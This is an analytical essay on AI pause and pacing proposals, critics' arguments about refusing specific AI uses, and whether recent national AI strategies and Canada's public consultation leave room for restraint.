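Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier (2026) of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for technological progress, argue that a pause would hinder learning, because people come to understand a technology by building and deploying it. They write, "You cannot design institutions for technology you’ve frozen". They add that safety has improved through deployment, and that the catastrophes predicted by advocates of a pause have not happened.

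A commenter on Hanson's blog agreed that brilliant new insights were unlikely but thought they were unnecessary. The commenter argued that companies make careless mistakes when they rush, and could avoid them by thinking more about existing safety ideas. Koopman and Frazier's argument also fits a ban on AI better than a pause in training, since a society that stopped training larger models could still learn from the ones it had, though not about problems that appear only in stronger models.

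The objection is much weaker if the pause has a research goal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. If developers could agree on the milestone, they would have a test for when to resume, which the 2023 letter lacked.

### Limits and better algorithms

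A pause also needs a limit that means something. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested the total computation in a training run. But developers keep learning to get more from the same computation. If *C* is the computation a company may use and *A* is the efficiency with which it uses it, then effective computation is:

*E* = *A* × *C*

With *C* fixed, *E* still grows as fast as *A*. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated such gains by combining public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and training models with equal amounts of computation. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, a little less than doubling every year. A cap on computation would not have prevented these gains. But the experiments were small and used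 fairly easy tests, so the rate at the frontier may differ.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

Pachocki's limits would avoid part of this difficulty because they are based on results instead of computation. One measure he suggests is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Lower loss means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain level. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores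 of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, a limit on loss would give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

Companies might also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still think the limit would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

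That scheme could also limit research itself. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies devote to improving AI, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. It counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, since companies would otherwise relabel such work as something else.

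A cap on the size of training runs may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large runs. In his invented example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. Developers confined to small runs would miss most of that gain. However, Davidson is asking whether AI could rapidly accelerate AI research, and he guesses that this effect would slow that acceleration only slightly.

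Despite these flaws, Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures for pacing, and he says that a complete scheme would need to mitigate the drawbacks of loss. His findings are strong evidence against a pause defined by a single number, but anyone designing a better pause would also need evidence like this.

### The democratic case for asking only how

Most of these arguments concern frontier training and have little bearing on AI in a school or a court. Defenders of the Canadian consultation can instead argue that voters elect a government partly to decide which questions deserve attention. Mark Carney's Liberals won the 2025 federal election, and ministers who favour adoption will answer for it at the next one. Officials also have limited time, and a consultation that reopened every decision would never produce a strategy. Above all, a consultation is advisory, and the people who answered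 Canada's survey were self-selected and had no mandate to overrule Parliament.

When BetaKit asked Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, why the government should promote AI adoption at all, he mainly cited fairness (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*). He said AI should be "available and accessible and beneficial for all people in Canada". He wanted to avoid a digital divide in which only early adopters gained, and he thought the government should also reduce the risks for everybody. He compared AI to rural broadband, the public broadcaster CBC, and the pencils and pens that schools provide. He agreed that AI is foundational in the way reading and writing are.

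Solomon has a point that if the government did nothing, wealthy companies and confident users would adopt AI anyway, and the people left behind would mostly be those with less money or training. But broadband and the CBC give people access to something they can decline. A pupil whose teacher sets work for a chatbot has much less choice, and a defendant has none if a court uses AI to sort case files. Pencils are a closer comparison because schools make pupils use them, but schools also decide when to keep other tools, such as calculators, out of exams.

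A mandate for adoption in general does not settle each use, even if every voter cares about AI and understands the issues. Suppose that five voters consider three possible uses and support whichever party agrees with them on most:

| Voter | AI in hospitals | AI in schools | AI in courts | Party supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | For adoption |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | For adoption |
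| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | For adoption |
| 4 | No | No | No | Against |
| 5 | No | No | No | Against |

The party for adoption wins by three votes to two, yet each of the three uses would lose by the same margin in a separate vote. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. The example shows that a government cannot infer support for any particular use from winning an election, though its voters are invented and so are not evidence of Canadian opinion. The inference is even weaker in real elections, because people also vote on housing, taxes and trade.

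Different elections can also produce conflicting mandates, and each side can claim that voters chose it. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) reports that after the 2026 midterms in the United States, members of the new Congress wanted heavier AI regulation than the administration did.

Limited time is a better reason to keep a discussion of restraint short than to leave it out. Canada could have added one question to its survey, asking which uses the government should delay or rule out. The answers would not have bound anyone, so asking would have carried little risk. The federal government has a better defence on schools, because education is a provincial responsibility and the Vancouver parents could take their case to British Columbia, but that defence does not apply to courts or federal departments. A government can favour adoption and still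 refuse some uses, much as Lensen wants New Zealanders to be "critical and responsible adopters".

### Evidence for a hearing on the merits

Published reasons would support the view that pause proposals lost on their merits if they addressed what the advocates had requested, but some do not. *Stop the AI Pause* (April 2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, described the open letter as a call to freeze AI deployment and research, neither of which the signatories had requested. Johnson's remarks are also less sweeping than they sound. He ruled out a government moratorium but said companies should slow down if they wanted to. Two days earlier he had objected partly to haste, saying Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

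Stronger evidence would be an official analysis, finished before the decision, of what a pause would cost, how inspectors could verify it and how rivals would respond. Johnson cited no such analysis in the remarks that Reuters and Axios quote. Private researchers such as Dean and Larsen produced the most detailed work on these subjects, but published it two months after he ruled out a moratorium. Even pacing, the milder option, has no settled definition. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. Legislators can have sound doubts about such a vague proposal, but they cannot yet have weighed its drawbacks against its benefits.

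A rejection would best support this view if it came from a body that was free to recommend a pause and had examined one. Congress has that power, and the data-centre bill gave it a specific restraint to consider. But Leicht reports that moderate Democrats were calling the bill "idiocy" within hours of its introduction. They may have been right, and they may already have known the arguments well, but such a fast reaction reveals little about how carefully they had considered the arguments.

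Amodei's rejection is better documented than any of these. He runs a company that could stop its own training, and he gave his reasons in public: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he has a large financial interest in continuing, and he was deciding for one company.

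## The view that the pause campaign also narrowed the choice

Some critics of the 2023 open letter also wanted more restraint on AI, but of a different kind. They think arguing about whether to pause the training of larger models distracts people from deciding whether a hospital, a school or a benefits office should use AI at all. If they are right, a government could consider a pause thoroughly and still never consider refusing a system already on sale.

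### The Stochastic Parrots statement

The letter's signatories supported their warning by citing a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, objected on Twitter that "they basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", according to the Mail & Guardian. On 31 March 2023 Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

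The four agreed with some of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of more pressing dangers: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices. They wrote that the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and blamed it on decisions companies make for profit.

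That criticism is slightly unfair to the signatories, who also questioned where the race was heading. In their letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), they asked whether people should automate away all jobs or develop minds that might replace humans, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. But their central request to the laboratories concerned only the timing of training. They also treated disruption as certain, writing of the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause". The four critics rejected the idea that society's role was to "adapt" to such disruption.

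### What a training pause leaves alone

A hospital might test software that flags suspected tumours on scans, find that it misses more cancers among the hospital's patients than the vendor's figures suggest, and refuse to buy it. A six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4 would not keep this software out of the hospital, because the software already exists and the vendor could still sell it. Nor would the hospital's refusal delay any training run at a frontier laboratory.

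The two decisions also need different evidence. The hospital needs error rates for its own patients and a view of who is responsible when the software is wrong. A training halt needs a threshold, inspectors and some answer to what rivals will do. The two demands would be connected only if, say, the vendor planned to build its next version on a frontier model that the halt delayed.

The letter's organisers deliberately left existing systems alone. This makes the proposal easier to accept, since few companies would have to change anything. The critics consider it a serious gap, because most people meet AI through the systems already in use.

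### Warnings and inevitability

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of coming superintelligence makes AI harder to refuse. In "The AGI Mythology", a chapter of the institute's report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) criticise the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform well across a very wide range of tasks. They write that this promise adds "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company does not build AGI, another will. In their view, this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already affecting people.

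Brennan and colleagues extend the charge to people who warn that AGI could end humanity. They argue that such warnings can encourage an arms race, because they also imply that the United States cannot let China get the technology first. They add that the warnings have narrowed policy debate to "the two poles of accelerationism and deceleration". The philosopher Émile Torres makes a related accusation in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres says that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires believed them and funded it, and that the same movement then became alarmed at the pace.

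The causal claim is hard to establish. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success produced both the investment and the alarm. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, but the argument is plausible regardless of his affiliation.

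Many campaigners also reject the view critics attribute to them, that AI cannot be stopped. In Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a writer who wants to stop AI development altogether complains that the industry "has convinced itself and much of DC that we cannot stop". Campaigning for a halt makes little sense unless one believes it is possible. The critics' argument works better as a claim about side effects. When a campaigner describes AI as extremely powerful in order to stop it, a minister may take that as a reason to build it first.

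Part of AI Now's case is less convincing than it was in 2025, when Brennan and colleagues argued that the AGI story covered up the "shallowness" of existing models. By July 2026, the computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting as a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, was reporting that frontier AI agents were finding and exploiting real software vulnerabilities. But the point about inevitability does not depend on AI being weak, because people can also refuse a capable tool.

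### Whose knowledge counts

If the main question is when AGI will arrive and whether anyone can control it, the relevant experts are mostly the people who build AI. Brennan and colleagues think this pushes aside people who know the places where AI is used, such as nurses who want a say in how AI enters patient care and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. They write that in stories about AGI transforming work, workers appear as subjects of the change or as "collateral damage", and seldom as experts on it.

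Academic writing on existential risk shows this pattern. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They also argue that the extinction narrative is already shaping policy. They cite a 2023 speech in which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI", and California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms from the largest models.

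The Californian example also supports the other side. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it did not address the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. In 2024 the state acted on present harms and rejected the bill on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the critics' theory would predict.

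### Three manifestos compared

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue more broadly that people who fear AI, people who want to accelerate it and people who criticise its present harms all describe its future as largely fixed, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto-style text for each group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments intervene, represents the first group. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents the accelerationists, and DAIR, which published the Stochastic Parrots reply, represents the critics. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and whether people can still change AI's course. They based their conclusion mainly on the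 answers to the last question.

| Text | Expected course of AI | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Governments jointly halt or strictly control development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Markets and technology bring abundance | Regulation, which would bring stagnation |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI entrenches existing inequality | Communities take power over research and may refuse to build |

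Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three accounts deterministic because each presents a single future that only its own favoured remedy can change, or that only its opponents can spoil. This stretches the word, since "AI will kill us unless governments stop it" is a conditional forecast that leaves the central choice open. DAIR goes further and, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge, defends the right not to build a harmful system at all. A weaker version of Oldenburg and Papyshev's finding is more convincing. Someone who thinks only a global halt would be enough has little reason to spend time on a two-year moratorium in schools, and someone who thinks only a redistribution of power would be enough may be just as impatient with it.

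The study is weak evidence about the pause campaign in particular. Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text to represent each movement, and the 2023 letter is not among them. They also say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, so they cannot show that any of the texts removed an option from a government's agenda.

Their own alternative is "pragmatic" governance, in which officials run pilots, study the results and revise their policies. This approach has its own bias, because much of the evidence would come from systems already in use, so someone has to adopt a system before anyone can learn the reasons to refuse it. That is tolerable for scheduling software, but much less so for systems that could cause irreversible harm.

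### Pursuing both aims

In the 2023 Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The usual reply to the critics is that nobody has to choose between short-term and long-term risks. When Reuters asked Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, about the criticism, he said that people should take both seriously.

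Many of the letter's signatories were worried about active harms. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through conversations. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and the environment. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and the people who replied may be unusual, but their responses suggest that the campaign's supporters had broader concerns than its critics assumed. The responses also support the critics' argument, because the public heard one headline demand from people with many different worries.

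Later campaigns have combined the demands more explicitly. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) describes a declaration that pairs a ban on superintelligence with legal liability for companies whose AI causes harm. In a January 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 72 percent wanted such liability and 69 percent supported prohibiting superintelligence until developers prove it safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41 percent supported both, since the two figures add to 141. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the US House in Michigan, called for a pause on AI models and data-centre construction, according to Common Dreams (2026).

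The critics have called for halts too. In April 2026 AI Now published a toolkit to help states and cities stop the expansion of data centres. Companies use data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones, so stopping the expansion could serve both the critics and the pause campaign, though the hospital would still have to decide about its software.

### Evidence on competition for attention

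*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

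As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a change of +0.11, which chance could easily explain. In that experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

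This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

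Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly favours the view that concern about extinction can coexist with concern about present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risk made up only a small part of reporting on AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that search interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose, and that organisations in the field kept attracting funding. They also note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. This evidence cannot show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings about extinction.

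Discussion of existential risk is most likely to displace discussion of other AI risks where policymakers have the least time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that existential risk dominated Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but defend this as normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. That defence is reasonable if national governments then take up the local questions. A better test of displacement than the summit's agenda would compare the hours, staff and money that legislatures and regulators gave to each kind of risk before and after March 2023.

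## Do national AI strategies treat adoption as settled?

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and how it plans to get it. If governments have already decided to adopt AI, as some critics believe, that decision should appear in these documents. Researchers have compared dozens of them but have mostly recorded what governments promise to do, so finding out what governments would refuse requires a separate reading.

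### What researchers have counted

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found much the same story in all four countries, in which AI was inevitable and hugely disruptive, rival countries were competing for it, and national leaders therefore had to act. The countries differed mainly in the future they hoped AI would bring. Bareis and Katzenbach call this performative politics. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) explains the term as meaning that the stories in a strategy help to create the kind of AI they describe. Bareis and Katzenbach interpreted these stories and did not count provisions, so their article cannot show how often governments considered slowing down or keeping AI out of a particular setting.

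In August 2026, Faveri and Bhasin published a much larger comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They checked 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had a strategy. Excluding documents that they could not obtain or that were not in English left 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They first read the texts to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread them to mark each item as present or absent.

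| Item | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Encouraging public consultations | Fewer than 30 |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Governments evidently agree much more about leading in AI than about consulting people on it. The list includes public-sector adoption of AI but has no item for slowing, refusing, withdrawing or banning it. "Encourage Public Consultations" appears under public-sector adoption.

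The lack of an item for restraint is mild evidence that strategies rarely provide for it. Faveri and Bhasin drew their items from the texts, so they would probably have given a common provision of this kind its own item. But they were not looking for restraint, and an occasional ban could fall under a broad item such as "Develop Legislation or Regulation". They also marked items only as present or absent, so a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter.

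By Faveri and Bhasin's count, 51 of the 74 strategies came out in 2022 or earlier, before the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. Officials writing then could have considered keeping AI out of courts or schools, but they could hardly have responded to a campaign that did not yet exist. More recent strategies are a fairer test of how governments respond to calls for a pause.

### Three separate claims

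Four such strategies appeared between January 2025 and June 2026. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the first, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and the government agreed on the day of publication to take forward all 50 recommendations. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July, and the Australian Government published its *National AI Plan* (2025) in December. The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), called "AI for All", the following June.

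A case for promoting AI adoption can contain three claims: that AI will spread, that it should spread, and that government should speed its spread. People can accept one without the others. Someone may expect online gambling to spread but wish it wouldn't, or welcome electric bicycles but see no reason for government to subsidise them.

The strategies tend to conflate these claims. In the foreword to the UK Government's response to Clifford, the prime minister wrote that AI is "already here" and would "turbocharge every mission" of the government. Australian officials use the heading "AI adoption will be vital for business success", which puts a judgement about what businesses ought to do in the form of a forecast. The Canadian government writes that "adoption will drive AI's benefits", which makes the benefits sound like a result of using AI, whatever it is used for.

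The Canadian government's figures show that it does not expect AI to spread fast enough by itself. Statistics Canada found that 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that 14.5 percent planned to do so by mid-2026. The government wants 60 percent by 2034. Reaching that from 14.5 percent would require a rise of about 5.7 percentage points a year, more than twice the increase businesses planned. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) reports that Canada will spend more than C$2 billion on expanding AI use and AI literacy. That money would be unnecessary if this much adoption were inevitable, so the spending depends on the claim that AI should spread, which needs evidence about what AI does for people.

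Some of that evidence is impressive. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a system called CHARTWatch monitors patients and warns staff when one is likely to deteriorate. The government cites a study that found 26 percent fewer unexpected deaths on the ward after the hospital turned it on. This is a strong reason for other hospitals to consider CHARTWatch, but it is little help in deciding whether a furniture shop needs a chatbot.

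According to the Canadian strategy, 78 percent of the firms that have not adopted AI say they do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government concludes, "That is not resistance; it is a translation problem." This must be true of some firms. Australian officials, for example, report that 26 percent of regional businesses are unaware of what AI could do for them, so those businesses have not weighed AI and rejected it. But a firm that has considered AI and found no use for it may be right, and the Canadian government offers no way to distinguish such firms from those that don't know what AI could do for them.

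American and Australian officials treat hesitation as an obstacle. The US plan describes healthcare as "especially slow to adopt" AI and attributes this partly to mistrust, according to *White House unveils AI strategy with healthcare focus* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Australian government lists "risk aversion" in the public service among the barriers it will address. But a hospital's caution could also be a sensible response to weak evidence, in which case the remedy would be better evidence or a different product.

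Clifford makes the most careful case for speed, because he does not assume that AI's spread is certain. He writes that nobody can be sure what AI will look like in ten years, but that the risks of underinvesting "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He calls investing an "asymmetric bet" because Britain will still benefit from today's systems and from its spending on computing and skills if progress slows, and will have a stake in the technology and some say over it if progress continues.

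The bet makes more sense for investment than for adoption. A country that builds too many data centres mostly loses money, but a benefits office that adopts a faulty system can wrongly cut off the income of people who did not choose to take that risk. Clifford recommends testing and regulation elsewhere in the plan, but his comparison leaves out this harm, so it gives limited support to his advice to "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption".

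President Trump appeals to rivalry in the US plan, writing that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also calls for faster development and distribution of AI "across every field", according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. A reader could accept the need to lead in frontier AI and still reasonably question whether dominance is relevant to the use of AI in, for example, a family court.

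### What the strategies would refuse

The British, Australian and Canadian strategies do not mention a pause on AI, even to reject it, so the option fails the first of the five checks for a serious hearing. They also contain no procedure for withdrawing a system from a public service once it is in use. On the White House's web page for the American plan, three of the 15 headings under innovation contain the word "adoption", and none is about delay or withdrawal.

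All four governments do set some limits, however.

| Strategy | Phrase that assumes adoption | Closest provision to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| UK, January 2025 | "Push hard on cross-economy AI adoption" | Only successful pilots expand |
| US, July 2025 | A "try-first" culture | Purchasing rules against perceived ideological bias |
| Australia, December 2025 | "AI adoption will be vital for business success" | Criminal law on non-consensual deepfakes; possible further limits on "nudify" apps |
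| Canada, June 2026 | "Adoption will drive AI's benefits" | Privacy law against surveillance pricing |

The Australian government goes furthest. Besides the limits in the table, it has ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers mine creative work for training data. It also promises that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if harms require more regulation, but it does not specify what would prompt this. Canada's promise on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price, would restrict something companies may badly want to do.

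Most of these limits apply to misuse. A deepfake law, for example, punishes someone for using a tool to hurt another person. But a school might turn down an AI marking tool even if it works as advertised, because teachers learn about their pupils by marking. The strategies offer much less to a school that wants to make that choice.

The clearest examples of not deploying AI concern Indigenous peoples. In Australia's Kakadu National Park, rangers use drones and AI to find invasive grass, but they keep the drones away from sacred sites, and the Traditional Owners govern how the data are used. The Canadian government supports Indigenous self-determination over how people build and use AI in Indigenous contexts. For everyone else, it endorses "individuals deciding when and how AI belongs in their daily lives". That could include deciding against AI, but the government does not back that choice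 with any right, such as a right to have a person handle a benefit claim.

The Australian government makes workers a stronger promise, that their voices and unions "must guide decisions on technology adoption". This gives a union some basis for opposing a system. But the government describes the aim of talks with workers and unions as "cooperative adoption", and it does not give workers a veto.

If government departments follow the British plan, they will reject some individual AI systems. Clifford wants them to test AI in small pilots, evaluate them, publish the results and expand only a select number that succeed. He also wants every regulator to report each year on how it has enabled growth and innovation driven by AI, but he proposes no matching report on harmful uses that regulators have prevented. If regulators remain too cautious, he suggests that the government consider a central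 body that could license AI pilots even where a sector's own rules forbid them.

In the United States, individual states may be the best place to seek a refusal of AI. The White House wants to keep federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, but without interfering with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). A state rule keeping chatbots out of classrooms could be judged burdensome or prudent. The federal government wants AI tried first, but it is also willing to reject some AI as a customer. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes an executive order expected to revise purchasing guidelines to remove perceived ideological bias from language models.

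Refusal also becomes harder after adoption. Tran points out that an agency leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite its software, move large datasets and retrain its staff, so it can have full legal authority over a service but no practical way to change it. Tran also finds that the usual international indicators mostly don't measure how feasible it is to leave. Clifford recommends contract clauses that make suppliers "regularly assess and adopt newer technologies". A government that wanted to be able to reverse an adoption could add a clause requiring suppliers to keep that possible.

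Strategies are mainly plans for investment and promotion, and governments usually put prohibitions in legislation, which could explain much of this silence. The European Union, for example, bans social scoring and several other uses through its AI Act, so their absence from a French or German strategy would prove little. The four strategies show that these governments treat wider adoption as settled policy while accepting limits on particular uses. The Canadian government comes close to saying this directly. It promises to keep updating its plan, but lists "the central importance of widespread adoption" among the principles it deliberately built the plan on.

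### Does calling AI inevitable change minds?

No well-known experiment has tested whether describing AI as inevitable changes public support for restricting it. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments varied the risks and benefits people read about, but not how certain AI's spread appeared. Researchers could test this cheaply by telling a random half of participants that AI in schools is certain to spread, then asking everyone whether they would support a two-year halt.

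Psychologists have run similar experiments on other subjects. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Partisans tended to find a candidate more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they supported his opponent. This suggests that people come to accept what they expect to happen, as critics of inevitability framing fear.

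A later experiment complicates this. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that lower speed limits were definitely coming, and others that there was still a chance they would not. Compared with a control group, the first group viewed the lower limits more favourably and the second viewed them less favourably. If AI works the same way, a minister who calls its spread almost inevitable might provoke more opposition than one who makes no forecast.

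The same tendency can also make people more accepting of restrictions. In 2018 Laurin reported that San Francisco residents became less opposed to a ban on plastic water bottles once it took effect. A moratorium on AI in schools might likewise gain support after it began, giving both sides another reason to care about the default.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. An election or a new speed limit comes on a known date and covers everyone, whereas AI spreads gradually and people can often decline to use it. Canadians are still divided, with 34 percent saying AI is good for society and 36 percent saying it is harmful, according to their government's strategy.

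## Does the design of a consultation change what governments hear?

In November 2025 the pollster Alex Kohut asked 1,687 Canadians what attitude they wanted their government to take towards AI. The Canadian Press reported on CJME's website that 60 percent preferred a sceptical government that did its best to protect people from harm, while 40 percent preferred a supportive one that made sure the economy benefited. The federal government had just finished a much larger consultation on AI that did not offer participants that choice.

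The 30-day consultation drew about 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants, an average of fewer than six each out of a possible 26. Kohut suspected that some people gave up because the form was long and included compulsory open-ended questions. He thought it would mainly suit people in the industry who could fill it in during office hours. According to ISED, 83 percent of participants said they were answering as individuals, though these could include people who work in the industry. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35 percent worked in information technology.

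### The 26 questions

ISED grouped its questions under eight headings.

| Heading | Questions | Main subject | Closest opening for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | Keeping Canada's research edge | What keeps research "ethically grounded" |
| Accelerating adoption | 3 | Where AI has most potential, what blocks it, how to measure success | The word "responsible" before "uptake" |
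| Commercialization | 3 | Growing competitive AI companies | None |
| Champions and investment | 4 | Helping those companies expand | None |
| Safety and public trust | 3 | Building trust while addressing risks | Which regulations AI products need |
| Education and skills | 3 | AI literacy | Awareness of AI's limitations |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Gaps in computing, data and connectivity | How much computing capacity Canada needs |
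| Security | 3 | Threats, and uses of AI in defence | How to reduce future threats |

None of the 26 questions is about whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly or keep it out of any setting. The question about regulations left the most room for such views, since a respondent could answer it by proposing a ban. The adoption questions left much less. Officials asked how Canada could tell that it was "meaningfully engaging with and adopting AI". If a hospital tests a system and rejects it, that counts as a failure under a simple measure of adoption.

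The online form also had prompts to help people answer. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces one, under a question about research, that mentions "where to compete, collaborate or defer". "Defer" here seems to refer to fields that Canada might leave to other countries, though on its own it sounds like an invitation to wait.

Narrow questions made sense for ISED, which wanted material for an economic strategy. Questions about tax credits or computing capacity usually produce more usable answers than a general one about whether AI is a good idea. But officials could have asked equally narrow questions about restraint, such as which public services should always offer a human alternative.

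### What happened to one objection

A nurse might have answered the adoption questions by saying that hospitals were bringing in generative AI before anyone knew whether it worked. ISED recorded this kind of worry, describing concern about "premature deployment" as widespread. Directly below, it lists four proposals: a national strategy for responsible adoption, tax incentives and other support for AI that raises productivity, strong safeguards in sensitive sectors such as health care, and public education to build trust in AI and explain its limits.

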